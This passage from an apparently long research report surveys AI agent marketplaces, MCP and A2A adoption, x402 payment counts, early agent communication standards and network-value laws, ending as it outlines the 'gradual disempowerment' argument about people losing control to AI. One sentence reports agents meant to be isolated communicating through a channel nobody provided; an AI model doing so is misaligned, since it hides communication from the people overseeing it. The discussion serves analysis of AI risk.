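| Llama Scout | 71 | 69 | 65 |
| Qwen3-235B | 44 | 80 | 65 |
| Qwen3-30B | 26 | 68 | 29 |
| Average | 60 | 79 | 57 |

Code contracts also raised the players' joint score from 77% to 89% of the maximum. Nearly all the improvement came from the three models that scored lowest without contracts, and the changes for the other three were within the margin of error. The three lowest scorers weren't necessarily weak models in general, since one of them, GPT-4.1, was among the best shoppers in Magentic Marketplace.

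In another version of the game, players swapped chips on the spot, so neither had to trust the other. There, code contracts raised the share of games that both players finished from 65% to only 71%. Binding contracts seem to help mainly when a promise is to be fulfilled later, as when one agent commissions work from another.

The judge made only three errors in 1,155 approved moves, so its mistakes don't explain the poor results with plain-language contracts. On boards where both players needed help with two moves, the contracts covered about 1.3 moves per player, so the players still had to arrange the rest. They arranged fewer extra deals under plain-language contracts than under code contracts, and often cited the contract as a reason not to trade.

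When only one player needed help, code contracts raised that player's score by 68% but made no significant difference to the stronger player's score. In a real market, the stronger player might not bother to sign. Enforcement also took no effort because the game tracked exactly which square a player had entered, whereas few contracts for professional work are so easy to check.

### The same traders under different rules

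Chupilkin (2026), in *Artificial Institutions*, varied the rules and the models. Four buyers each know what a good is worth to them, and four sellers each know what it costs them. The table shows the percentage of possible gains from trade that the agents achieved.

| Trading rule | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software matches sealed bids | 92.3 | 98.2 | 63.8 | 100.0 |
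| Sellers post prices | 68.2 | 74.8 | 54.8 | 68.2 |
| Buyers post prices | 68.0 | 85.8 | 51.1 | 59.8 |
| Continuous auction | 80.4 | 89.1 | 81.4 | 35.2 |
| Random pairs bargain | 54.4 | 57.1 | 33.2 | 81.0 |

Under the first rule, everyone submits a price and a program matches the highest bids with the lowest asking prices. In the continuous auction, agents arrive one at a time and can accept a standing offer, post their own or pass.

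The trading rule accounts for 32% of the variance in these 20 averages and the model for 22%. The remaining 46% reflects how particular rules and models combine, as well as luck. The rules mattered somewhat more than the models in this sample, but no rule was best for every model. Gemini achieved all the possible gains with sealed bids and only 35.2% in the continuous auction, while Sonnet did better in the continuous auction.

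Random pairing matches some buyers with sellers whose costs are too high, so even agents that made every profitable trade would average only about 84%. Gemini came close to that limit, so random pairing caused nearly all of its loss. Sonnet reached only 33.2%, and most of its loss came from its own bargaining.

More capable models can also trade poorly under market rules that work well for people. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in a continuous auction, a format in which human traders do well. Over five rounds, GPT-5.4 averaged 53% of the possible gains and Gemini 3.1 Pro 70%, while the smaller GPT-5.4 mini averaged 87%.

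The GPT-5.4 agents mostly improved their offers one cent at a time and waited for the other side to give in, so many rounds ended before they had traded. Longer rounds might have helped. Three models are too few to show that smaller ones make better traders, but the whole group can end up worse off when each agent bargains hard.

### Markets with real goods and real work

The strongest test with real possessions is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). In December 2025, 69 employees each got a $100 budget and told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then negotiated on Slack without asking for approval and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The employees met to exchange the goods, which included a snowboard and 19 ping-pong balls.

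Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel under the same rules. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. People exchanged goods only for the deals made in one of the all-Opus runs, so the comparison between models relies on deals that nobody carried out. The participants learned which run was real only after they had rated the results.

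In the mixed runs, people with Opus agents completed about two more deals than people with Haiku agents. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, and the median price was $12. One broken bicycle sold for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku. The participants hardly noticed the difference. They rated the fairness of Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 was perfectly fair.

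The price differences don't show that stronger models made the market as a whole more capable, because a better price for the seller is a worse one for the buyer. The real run produced 186 of the 782 deals across all four runs, and the other three averaged about 199. Two of those three mixed stronger and weaker agents, so there is no sign that the weaker agents reduced total trade. However, deal counts don't measure how much people valued what they got. The traders were also colleagues, who had little need for identity checks, escrow or reputation.

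In *Diagon*, Liu, Shang and Jin (2026) built a market in which 25 agents running on five small models traded tasks such as data analysis and document editing. Each agent had private instructions and scripts for one of five specialist skills. After subtracting the cost of computing, trading produced 1.58 times as much value per completed task as having each agent do its own tasks.

This is unusually direct evidence that trade between specialists can raise combined competence. But the skills were private only because the researchers made them private. Giving every agent a copy of all the files might have produced the same gain without a market.

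Coordination, which included bidding, choosing a contractor, evaluating the work and deciding what to pay, also used so many tokens that contracts for single tasks weren't worthwhile, so each contract covered ten. Buyers underpaid for 14% of the work that met the required standard. When Liu and colleagues let agents see which model family they were dealing with, trade between families fell sharply, and neither quality nor wealth improved. Telling agents more about each other's identity can therefore reduce the mixing of skills that makes a market useful.

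### Which weaknesses better rules can fix

Rules make up for weak agents best when they take over a step that ordinary code can do exactly, such as matching bids, transferring chips or checking a contract for losses. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts with nine models. The weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of cases, the middle group in 0.6% and the strongest in none.

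Liang and Xu recommend an automatic profit check for weaker models, which could block such contracts. The check couldn't replace them with the better contracts that a stronger model would have negotiated. Leaving aside the cost of delay, the strongest models achieved 98.9% of the possible gains and the weakest 91.0%.

Good rules can also fail if agents don't understand them. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) compares a matching rule under which nobody can benefit from lying about their preferences with one that lacks this guarantee. The choice of rule affected honesty more in some models than in others, possibly because the descriptions of the rules were too complex for the models.

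Agent protocols mostly don't set such rules. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that MCP, x402 and ERC-8004 don't determine who gets a resource that several agents want. None of the market experiments compared trading over A2A or AP2 with trading without them, so the experiments are better evidence that search and market design matter than that those protocols do.

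Simulated customers also hide some mistakes. In Magentic Marketplace, customers state exactly what they need, and their needs never change. In Project Deal, by contrast, one agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to one they already had. The markets are also small, with two to 400 agents, so they can't show what happens when thousands of sellers flood a registry or one owner creates hundreds of fake identities.

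Results from a single round of shopping may not last either. The agents in Magentic Marketplace didn't learn from earlier purchases. *Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets* (Lucier, Immorlica and colleagues, 2026) models a market that learns from customers' searches and feedback. In this model, making the same search easier leaves customers better off in the long run. But search that reveals more about each product can leave them worse off if the market sees only aggregate feedback, because the market may then learn less about which products suit them.

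## What is measured in real use: tools, adoption and payments

In Project Deal and the other market experiments, researchers could see every message and every payment. In ordinary use, most of this stays in private logs, so outsiders have to rely on what developers and agents leave in public. For example, a developer publishes a server that searches EDGAR, other people download it, some of them add it to an application's settings, an agent calls it, and the call may help finish a valuation. Public counts are good for published servers, rough for downloads and settings, and almost nonexistent for calls and finished jobs.

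### What 177,000 public tools do

Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, collected 177,436 MCP tools that developers made public between November 2024 and February 2026, from 19,388 servers on GitHub and Smithery, a commercial registry. Stein started with 73,338 candidate servers, dropped those with no GitHub stars, used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to remove entries that weren't MCP servers, and kept only servers that clearly described their tools.

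Claude then sorted the tools by kind of work, using O*NET, the US government's catalogue of occupational tasks, and by effect. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the model, for example by editing a file or sending an email. Fourteen people each checked 100 tools and agreed with Claude on the kind of work 78% of the time and on the effect 81% of the time, so small differences between categories mean little.

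Stein estimated use from monthly downloads in the main JavaScript and Python package libraries, which had figures for 3,854 of the servers.

| Finding | Result | What Stein counted |
|---|---|---|
| Software and IT work, share of tools | 67% | All 177,436 tools |
| Software and IT work, share of downloads | 90% | Downloads of 3,854 servers |
| Action tools, share of use | From 27% to 65% | The same downloads, each treated as one use of every tool on the server |
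| New servers made with AI help | From 6% (January 2025) to 62% (February 2026) | Signs of an AI coding tool in a server's first month |

Download counts don't measure how often agents call a server. A company that starts a coding agent on 100 new machines can generate 100 downloads of a server that no agent ever calls, while an analyst who installs the EDGAR server once and calls it 10,000 times generates one. The counts also leave out servers that run on other people's machines and the ready-made connectors in chatbots. Stein warns that download counts might mostly show what developers are trying out. Smithery recorded uses for part of 2025, and IT tools made up 80% of those, compared with 90% of downloads. Software's lead therefore seems real, though downloads probably exaggerate it.

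The shift towards action tools is harder to interpret because Stein had no separate figures for each tool. Suppose a browser server has 20 action tools, a search server has one perception tool, and each server is downloaded 100 times. Stein's method would count 2,000 uses of action tools and 100 of perception tools, even if agents searched more often than they clicked. The rise to 65% is therefore good evidence that people increasingly install servers that let agents act, but weaker evidence of how often agents do so.

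Much of that rise came from general-purpose tools, such as those that control a web browser. Browser tools work on websites that don't publish an MCP server, so some of MCP's growth is in tools that reduce the need for other connectors.

A larger count seems to contradict the software figure. Tang, Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol*, extracted 1,328,233 tools from the source code of servers listed on 17 marketplaces and found that 85% of them serve fields other than software development. They included many obscure servers that Stein left out, but the difference in categories probably explains more of the gap. Stein's category covers designing, implementing and maintaining all kinds of IT systems, including search and security tools, so a tool that queries a sales database could count as IT work in one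 study and as business in the other. The 67% figure is best quoted with a note on how broad the category is.

### How much of the supply goes unused

The combined total of marketplace listings overstates the supply of servers because marketplaces list many of the same ones. Tang and colleagues found 368,754 valid listings but only 124,267 different servers, an average of about three listings per server.

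Many of those servers are also abandoned or experimental. *A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol* (Chidambaram, Dalle Lucca Tosi and Cabot, 2026) found 148,919 MCP-related repositories on GitHub in June 2026. Only 33,319 of them, or 22%, contained code, had been active since the start of 2025 and had at least three stars, three contributors or 50 commits (saved changes). These criteria are lenient, but the researchers checked a sample of 380 and judged 96.8% to be genuine projects.

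Even a working server may not stay available. *Exposed by Design* (2026) cites an estimate of at least 21,000 MCP servers reachable over the internet in May 2026. In one of the paper's scans, 464 servers responded, but 193 of them (41.6%) were unreachable about three days later. Many seem to have been temporary deployments on shared hosting. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) sampled 150 servers, from popular to obscure, and also found listed addresses that timed out or returned errors. An agent that picks an unfamiliar server from a registry may therefore have to try several before one responds.

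The best public evidence of which servers people choose comes from settings files, which tell an application which servers to connect to. In *MCP-Eco*, Tounoussi, Sayagh and colleagues (2026) gathered 78,302 candidate servers and searched public repositories for these files. They found 9,200 entries and matched 5,975 to a known server. Removing duplicates left 5,138 pairs of a repository and a server.

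If every pair involved a different server, 6.6% of the candidates would appear in somebody's settings. The true share is lower if several repositories chose the same popular servers. It could be higher if some of the 3,225 unmatched entries refer to servers on the list, but even if each of those pointed to a different server, the total would reach only 11%.

That limit applies only to the public sample. Tounoussi and colleagues could not see private settings, and they looked for files in just twelve standard locations. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) shows why this search could miss many files. Of the 1,723 applications using MCP that it examined, 85.2% keep their list of servers in a file, but only 30.7% of those use the most common file name, `mcp.json`. Conversely, a server listed in a settings file may be unused.

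There seems to be no good recent figure for how many servers a typical application connects to. Majeed and colleagues cite a figure of 80.9% of clients connecting to a single server, from *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025), which covered 341 clients from four marketplaces. That figure is over a year old, and it describes what the clients could do more than what their users did. If most applications still connect to only one or two servers, the dense network that patchwork AGI requires is a long way off, however many servers the registries list.

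Many of the unused tools are duplicates. Tang and colleagues sorted the tools into 58,915 capabilities. Nearly every tool (98.5%) had a substitute, and about three-quarters had 20 or more. For example, 18 tools send an email through Gmail. If one handled nearly all the traffic, the other 17 would provide a backup but no new ability. However, 15% of the pairs that the sorting treated as equivalent turned out not to be comparable.

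Nearly a quarter of the capabilities each depend on only one tool. These tools number about 14,700, roughly 1% of the total, but losing them would narrow the range of tasks agents can attempt more than losing hundreds of thousands of duplicates would. The number of tools is therefore a poor measure of what MCP adds to aggregate competence.

Majeed and colleagues also looked at what control users have before a tool runs. MCP's specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call, but only 37.2% of the applications pause for approval. More (77.2%) let users turn servers or tools on and off in advance, and 20.0% have neither control. Skipping approval saves the user time on every call, but someone then has to find any mistakes later.

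### Support for A2A and use of it

When A2A joined the Agentic AI Foundation in August 2026, A2A Protocol described the standard as "backed by over 150 organizations". This figure comes from the standard's promoters. The Linux Foundation, which hosted A2A at the time, had published it in April. Three months after the move, *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Rijo, 2026) reported that only 5 of 22 AI firms use A2A.

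The second figure deserves little weight. It appears in a picture caption in PPC Land, an advertising technology publication, and has no known primary source. The caption doesn't identify the 22 firms or explain how anyone established what they use. Even if the 22 were a random sample, the share of all AI firms using A2A could plausibly be anywhere between 10% and 43%.

The two figures are compatible because a company can support a standard without using it. Support may mean being named in an announcement, adding the protocol to a cloud platform or building it into a software library. Google named more than 50 partners when it announced A2A in April 2025, almost six weeks before the first tagged release. Google Cloud, Amazon and Microsoft have since built A2A into their platforms, which makes it easier for customers to adopt but doesn't show how many have.

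A measure of use would count the tasks agents pass to each other, especially between companies. Good public figures on this don't seem to exist. A2A Protocol reports that the standard is used in production in supply chains, financial services and mobile platforms, but gives no volumes.

In the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*, an engineer at the cloud data company Eon describes an internal assistant made up of several specialist agents. When three of them had to move into separate processes, the team connected them through A2A instead of designing a custom interface for each. The protocol didn't carry the identity of the person asking, or enough information about where an answer came from for someone else to check it. Running it in production exposed three further problems, but Eon would choose A2A again.

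This is real use, but all the agents belong to Eon, so the team never had to find, trust or pay a stranger's agent. A2A saved the team some design work. The account appears on the website of the foundation that hosts A2A, which has little reason to publish failures.

Advertising provides a rare estimate of how much work a shared standard saves between companies. Jochen Schlosser, chief technology officer of the advertising company Adform, estimates that custom integrations with the platforms that sell publishers' advertising space take 250 to 350 days of work (Rijo, 2026, *Neither of ad tech's two AI agent protocols runs at scale*). He estimates that a shared standard would cut this to 50 days, a reduction of 80% to 86%. This is one executive's estimate, and the saving is still mostly a forecast because neither of the industry's two competing agent protocols is in wide use yet.

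### What agents pay each other

Payments over x402 are easier to count than calls or tasks because they settle on public blockchains. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) counted 136.7 million payments on Base, the main blockchain they studied, between September 2025 and June 2026. They totaled $44.1 million and averaged about 32 cents each.

A real purchase moves money to somebody else, so Ling and colleagues traced where the money came from and where it ended up. They classed a payment as fictitious if a wallet paid itself, or if the money circulated within a group of wallets and never left. They classed it as internal if some money left the group but the payer and recipient both belonged to it, usually because one source had funded the wallets. They left the rest unattributed. The averages below are calculated from their totals.

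| Type of payment | Share of payments | Share of value | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious | 21.2% | 54.1% | 82 cents |
| Internal to a linked group | 63.8% | 16.8% | 9 cents |
| Unattributed | 15.0% | 29.1% | 63 cents |
| All | 100% | 100% | 32 cents |

The overall average of 32 cents is not the typical size of a real purchase, because it combines many tiny internal payments with larger ones that moved no money to anyone new. Three wallets alone paid themselves about 27 million times in November 2025.

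Ling and colleagues call only the first group manufactured. Internal payments could be real purchases between customers' agents, recorded by a platform that holds money for them. But the 31.6 million payments that the largest such group, lnpay, made into one wallet are hard to read as purchases, because the wallet sent 98.3% of the money it took in back to the original funder.

Real spending by independent buyers lies between $187,861 (about $670 a day) and $20.3 million (about $72,000 a day). The lower figure counts only unattributed money that demonstrably reached a service in the main public catalogue, while the upper figure includes everything that Ling and colleagues couldn't prove fictitious. Real spending may be well above the minimum because private services don't appear in the catalogue. Even the maximum is very small for a payment system with more than 100 million recorded transactions.

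These transactions were cheap to fake. The facilitators that process x402 payments covered the blockchain fees, which Ling and colleagues estimate at about $356,000 for all 136.7 million transactions. Some public lists rank services by number of transactions, which gave operators a reason to inflate their counts. From October 2025 to January 2026, the number of paying wallets fell from 175,234 to 14,581 while payments per wallet rose from 23 to 832, whereas growing demand would normally bring in more buyers.

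The largest sustained fall in payments began on 1 January 2026, the day the main facilitator started charging a fee per payment. Some large groups of wallets were winding down in the same weeks, so the fee may not fully explain the fall.

Few sellers earned much. The catalogue's 25,163 listings on Base had 811 payment recipients between them, two of which accounted for 77% of the listings. Only 249 recipients had ever received $10 or more. When Ling and colleagues contacted the 910 websites behind the listings, 474 still responded with a payment request.

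The total depends on what counts as an x402 payment. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) explains that an x402 payment looks the same on the blockchain as any other transfer authorised by the same method, so counting all such transfers gives only an upper limit. Ling and colleagues counted only transfers processed by known facilitators, which removed 2.5% of the transfers but cut the total value from $772 million to $44.1 million. Neither count shows whether a language model or an ordinary script decided to pay.

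There seem to be no comparable public figures for AP2 or the card networks' schemes. Their payments don't appear on a public ledger, so outsiders would have to rely on the companies' own numbers. More agents can pay than before. Stein counted 47 MCP servers with payment tools in January 2025 and 1,578 in February 2026, but how much those agents buy from independent sellers is unknown.

### Whether more connection leads to more finished work

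No public field data link the number of tools or agents a system can reach to the amount of work it completes. Stein measured downloads, Tounoussi and colleagues measured settings, and Ling and colleagues measured payments, but none of them observed whether a job got done.

The closest result comes from a benchmark in which Tang and colleagues gave four models sets of candidate tools, either as a plain list or grouped by function. Grouping raised each model's task completion rate, by up to 12 percentage points when there were many tools to choose from. This supports the idea that well-organised registries help, but the benchmark tested how to present tools, not how many connections an agent needs.

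A simple comparison over time would mislead even if companies published their logs. Monthly downloads of the servers Stein tracked rose from about 80,000 in January 2025 to 14 million in February 2026, and models improved greatly over the same months. If agents finished more work in 2026, either change could explain it. Better models may also lead people to connect more tools, since there is little point in giving 20 tools to a model that keeps choosing the wrong one.

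A company could separate the effect of better models from that of new infrastructure by connecting some teams before others. Suppose, with invented figures, that every team's agents complete 60% of their tasks in March. In April every team gets a better model, but only half of them, picked at random, also get new MCP servers. If the completion rate rises to 72% for teams without the servers and 80% for teams with them, the servers added 8 points and the better model probably accounts for most of the other 12. A company like PayPal could run this test through its tool gateway. To find out whether models and infrastructure are complements, it would also have to keep some teams on the old model and give half of those the new servers.

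AI-written connectors make it harder to separate the two causes. Stein found signs of AI help in 62% of the servers published in February 2026, most often from Claude Code. A single sign was enough, such as a commit that named an AI tool as co-author, so the figure includes both servers that AI wrote from scratch and servers where it only fixed a typo. It also misses any help that left no label. AI clearly helps build a large share of new servers, but the exact share is uncertain.

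In terms of C = f(M, I), infrastructure then depends partly on model capability. A better model raises competence directly and also through what it builds:

dC/dM = ∂f/∂M + (∂f/∂I) × (dI/dM).

If competence is C = M × I, with M = 0.5 and I = 0.4, then C is 0.20. If a better model raises M to 0.6 and nothing else changes, competence rises to 0.24. If the model also writes connectors that raise I to 0.5, competence rises to 0.30. Crediting the protocols with all the gain from better infrastructure would overlook the model's part in building it.

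That second effect is probably smaller than the growth in servers suggests, because an AI-written server that duplicates 20 others barely raises I.

Counting servers may also become less informative. Stein points out that if agents learn to write reliable tools whenever they need them, developers may publish fewer, so the public supply could shrink while agents become able to do more. Such counts already miss some connections between agents. In August 2026, the independent evaluator METR reported that agents meant to be isolated from each other had communicated through a channel nobody had provided.

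## Earlier standards for agents and for trade

Models and the infrastructure connecting them have improved together since 2024, which makes their effects hard to separate. Older standards offer a rough way to separate them, because researchers designed these standards long before programs could reliably interpret ordinary language. From 1980 to the mid-2000s, they developed ways for programs to announce tasks, find each other and exchange requests.

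### The Contract Net

Smith (1980), in *The Contract Net Protocol*, describes how a computer with work to give out can find another computer to do it. The main example is a simulated network that uses sensors to map vehicle traffic:

1. A computer that needs sensor data, called the manager, broadcasts an announcement. It states the type of task, who may bid, what a bid must include and the deadline.
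2. Computers with sensors in the right area rank the announcements they have heard and bid on the one they prefer. One bid gives the computer's position and lists three sensors.
3. The manager compares the bids and sends an award, which names two of those three sensors.
4. The winner does the work and reports back. It can also divide the task and become the manager of the parts.

A2A standardises much of the last step but has no equivalent of the bidding.

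The Contract Net needed no directory, because a new computer could join by listening for announcements. But with broadcasting, the amount of reading grows quickly as the network grows. If 1,000 agents each announced 10 tasks a day, each agent would have to read about 10,000 announcements a day, or about 10 million in total. A manager could write only to suitable computers, but it would first have to identify them.

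The computers also needed a common language. Smith's system supplied a few general words, such as TASK and TYPE, and users had to add terms for their own subject, such as SENSOR. The computers all worked for the same system, so nobody had a reason to program one to exaggerate in its bids. A later version let dispatch centres at different transport companies trade vehicle-routing jobs, and its developers tested it on real data. Even simple programs could trade work when the task was easy to specify completely.

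### KQML and the FIPA language

The Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML) came out of a US defence research programme that began around 1990. Finin, Fritzson and colleagues (1994), in *KQML as an Agent Communication Language*, illustrate it with a query about IBM's share price. In the same format, Agent A could ask Agent C for a revenue figure like this:

```
(ask-one
  :sender    agent-a
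  :receiver  agent-c
  :language  KIF
  :ontology  COMPANY-FILINGS
  :content   (REVENUE acme 2025 ?amount))
```

The first word identifies the type of message for C, here a question that needs one answer. KQML reserved about two dozen such words, including ones for telling, subscribing and advertising. The content is in a formal language, here KIF, a form of logic. The ontology is a shared vocabulary that defines terms such as REVENUE and how they relate to each other. KQML let A name the vocabulary, but people still had to write it and build it into both agents.

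A could find C by asking a facilitator, an agent that kept a registry. C would advertise the questions it could answer, and the facilitator could then either recommend C to A or forward A's question to C. Each site or project typically had one facilitator.

The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards body set up in 1996, developed a similar language. *Specifying Protocols for Multi-Agent Systems Interaction* (Poslad, 2007) gives the example of a customer's agent that asks a hotel's agent to book a suite, using a vocabulary called Hotel. FIPA systems had one directory for looking up agents by name and another for looking them up by service. The service directory didn't record how competent or reliable a provider was, and A2A's Agent Cards don't either.

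FIPA also defined each type of message in terms of what the agents believe. When agent i informs agent j that φ is true, the definition is

- condition for sending: Bᵢφ ∧ ¬Bᵢ(Bifⱼφ ∨ Uifⱼφ)
- intended effect: Bⱼφ

In words, i must believe φ and must not think that j already has a view on whether φ is true, even an uncertain one. The aim is for j to believe φ too. But C's owner can't check what A believes, and the definition assumes that agents are sincere, which Poslad considers unrealistic for online commerce.

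### How far they spread, and why no further

Both languages spread through research but not much beyond it. Finin and colleagues list prototypes for engineering design and military transport planning. In *The current landscape of Agent Communication Languages*, Labrou, Finin and Peng (1999) wrote that, as of spring 1998, they knew of no published, deployed system that used FIPA's language. Poslad's internet survey in 2003 found 80 projects that reported using FIPA's standards, and nearly 150 agent systems joined a public test network called Agentcities. But in *Where Are All the Intelligent Agents?*, Hendler (2007) still saw few real-world uses of intelligent agents. In *Research Directions in Agent Communication*, Chopra, Artikis and colleagues (2013) conceded that their field's impact had been "somewhat muted".

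Labrou and colleagues, two of whom had worked on KQML from early on, acknowledged several problems with it. Different versions of KQML generally couldn't exchange messages, mainly because research groups had little to gain from making them compatible. An agent couldn't join a common registry just by sending it a message, so every project built its own. Researchers had debated what messages mean while neglecting naming, registration and security. No major company had shown interest, and the work had developed apart from the mainstream of the web.

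*A survey of agent interoperability protocols* (2025) also blames bulky XML encodings. XML can't explain KQML's difficulties, because KQML messages were lists in the style of the programming language Lisp. Labrou and colleagues suggested switching KQML to XML to bring agents closer to the web.

FIPA's shared vocabularies were probably a greater obstacle than the difficulty of its formal definitions, because developers couldn't ignore the vocabularies and needed a new one for each subject. Chopra and colleagues agreed that the formal definitions don't suit open systems, where nobody can inspect another agent's beliefs. The definitions made it hard to prove that an agent followed the standard, but they didn't stop agents from exchanging messages. Poslad reports that most developers ignored the definitions and relied on agreed sequences of messages instead. In tests in 1999 and 2001, three separate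 FIPA platforms needed only minor changes to work together.

Simpler web interfaces also drew developers away. Much of the web relied on two kinds of exchange, a request with a reply and a notification, while FIPA had about 20 message types. Huhns explains that web services also had their own standards for publishing, finding and calling a service. This helps explain why a hotel would choose a web interface for bookings, but not why so few companies wanted agents.

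Demand may have been lacking because the agents were weak. A program that could handle only the requests its developers had anticipated had little use for unfamiliar partners. If the developers had to write code for each partner's vocabulary anyway, they could just as well write a direct connector. The web grew enormously with equally limited software, but people read the pages and decided what to click.

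The history fits the idea that infrastructure adds little without capable agents, but it is a poor test of that idea because the infrastructure was weak too. If competence is agent capability times infrastructure (C = M × I), and both were at 0.2, competence would have been 0.04. Raising either one to 0.8 would have increased competence to only 0.16, while raising both would have increased it to 0.64. We therefore can't tell from the failure of the early standards whether weak agents or weak infrastructure was the greater limit.

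### The shipping container

Standardising shipping containers seems to have achieved a great deal, although the containers themselves have no intelligence. Dockworkers used to load sacks, barrels and crates piece by piece. A container of standard size can move between ships, trains and lorries without anyone unpacking it.

*Estimating the effects of the container revolution on world trade* (Bernhofen, El-Sahli and Kneller, 2015) analyses trade in individual products from 1962 to 1990. It uses differences in when countries opened their first container facilities and in how well products suit containers. Suppose, with invented figures, that two countries both have container ports by 1970. Their trade in shoes, which fit in containers, then grows by 60%, while their trade in coal, which mostly travels loose, grows by 20%. The extra 40 percentage points would be a rough estimate of the containers'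 effect.

According to The Economist's *The humble hero* (2013), which describes an earlier version of the study, containers raised trade between industrialised countries by an estimated 320% in the first five years and 790% over 20 years. The estimate for a free-trade agreement between two countries was 45% over 20 years.

There are good reasons not to credit all of this to the standard. Countries that expected their trade to grow had more reason to build container ports early. Comparing products helps with this, unless trade in manufactured goods, which tend to fit in containers, would have grown faster anyway. More trade also doesn't necessarily mean more output, since a country that starts importing shoes it used to make may not end up with more shoes.

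Ports also installed new cranes, and shipping companies ordered ships designed for containers. Bernhofen and colleagues start from historical accounts in which the container set off many such changes in technology and organisation, so their estimate covers the standard together with much of what people built around it. The container is good evidence that a standard can prompt valuable investment, but weaker evidence that it can raise output without other changes.

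### How much a larger network is worth

Promoters of networks often assume that a network's value grows much faster than its membership. Under Metcalfe's law, named after Bob Metcalfe, a co-inventor of the Ethernet networking standard, value grows roughly with the square of membership. Doubling a network from 100 to 200 members raises the number of possible links from 4,950 to 19,900, so its value roughly quadruples if every link is worth the same. Investors used the law during the dot-com bubble to justify pursuing growth before profit, since any network will eventually become profitable if its value grows this way and its costs grow only in proportion to membership. Briscoe, Odlyzko and Tilly (2006) criticise the law in *Metcalfe's Law Is Wrong*.

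Odlyzko and Tilly (2005) argue in *A refutation of Metcalfe's Law* that links are not equally valuable. Most people exchange many messages with a few contacts and none with nearly everyone else. If a member's most useful contact is worth 1, the next 1/2, the next 1/3 and so on, a thousand contacts are worth about 7.5 in total, not 1,000. The network's total value then grows roughly as n log n for n members, so doubling it from 100 to 200 members multiplies its value by about 2.3, compared with 4 under Metcalfe's Law.

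The two rules differ most when large networks merge. The Kurzweil Library's *Researchers* (2005) gives Odlyzko and Tilly's example of two networks with 1,048,576 members each. That number is 2²⁰, so under their rule merging multiplies the networks' combined value by 21/20, a gain of 5%. Metcalfe's law predicts a gain of 100%.

In *Metcalfe's Law Recurses Down the Long Tail of Social Networks*, Metcalfe replied that nobody, including the critics, had fitted the law to real data, and that it applies mostly to small networks approaching critical mass. Researchers have since tried to fit it, and *Metcalfe's Law*, a page on the writer Gwern Branwen's website, calls Odlyzko and Tilly's arguments poor and points to data from Facebook and Tencent that fit the square law. But a growing company also improves its products and gets better at selling advertising, so its value could rise with the square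 of its membership even if the links were worth much less.

The assumption that all links are equally valuable looks especially doubtful for AI agents. A nineteenth MCP tool for sending email through Gmail adds almost nothing, while the first tool that opens a useful private database could add a great deal. Both rules also ignore the harms of a larger network, such as the losses customers suffered in Magentic Marketplace when their agents saw more search results.

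### What language models change

Agent A no longer needs a formal vocabulary to ask for "annual revenue, adjusted for restatements". A language model can usually interpret the phrase, and can write code to convert the answer into another format. Under a draft directory standard published by the IETF (2026), ordinary programs search with fixed filters, while language-model clients can also match requests to plain-language descriptions. Two agents can also agree on a format between themselves, as with Agora.

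This removes what was probably the largest technical obstacle for KQML and FIPA. It also gives agents a reason to look for unfamiliar partners, because they can now use services their developers never anticipated. Two of the complaints from 1999 no longer apply either, since large companies back MCP and A2A, and both protocols build on ordinary web technology. These changes make wide adoption much more likely than it was for the older standards.

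However, better interpretation can make misunderstandings harder to notice. *A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2025) argues that MCP and A2A standardise the form of a message but leave the receiving model to interpret its meaning. An old FIPA agent that met an unknown term could reply with a standard "not-understood" message, and the work would stop. A language model asked for "last year's revenue" may guess whether that means the calendar year or the financial year, and return a plausible figure for the wrong one. It could pause the task and ask, but only if it notices the ambiguity. Some of the effort that once went into agreeing on vocabulary therefore shifts to verification.

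Language models also don't make other companies' agents honest. Smith could assume cooperation because every computer served one system, and FIPA assumed it in its definitions. But a seller on an open registry may profit from a false description. The comparison with containers is weakest here, because a crane can lift a container when only its weight is known, whereas an agent that buys a revenue table needs the figures to be right.

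## What gradual disempowerment would require of AI systems

Even if every AI agent did exactly what its owner asked, people could still lose control of their societies. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how this could happen simply because companies and governments keep replacing people with AI that works better or costs less. It would not require a coup, a sudden jump in AI capability or any single superhuman system.

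### The argument

People steer large institutions deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. Institutions also need people to do the work, which Kulveit and colleagues think is probably a more important source of influence and easier to overlook. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and household spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Companies make what people want because people earn money and spend it. If AI did most of the work, much less of that money would reach workers.

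Governments also need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, all of whom can refuse to cooperate. States funded by oil revenue depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them, and the same might be true of a state funded by AI profits. In culture, ideas that badly harmed the communities holding them have tended to die out with those communities, but AI systems could keep such ideas alive without human followers.

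One institution may not be able to make up for the failure of another. If AI took most jobs, a government could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income, but citizens would then rely on the state for money when it no longer needed their taxes. AI companies could also spend part of their profits lobbying against limits on AI.

In the milder version of gradual disempowerment, people stay wealthy but have less and less say in what the economy does. In the severe version, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until many people can't afford basic necessities.

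### What AI systems would have to be able to do

The scenario would still require AI systems, taken together, to compete successfully with people in almost every role that society depends on. To do so, they would need at least four abilities, which models and infrastructure would supply in different proportions.

| Ability | What a better model adds | What better infrastructure adds |
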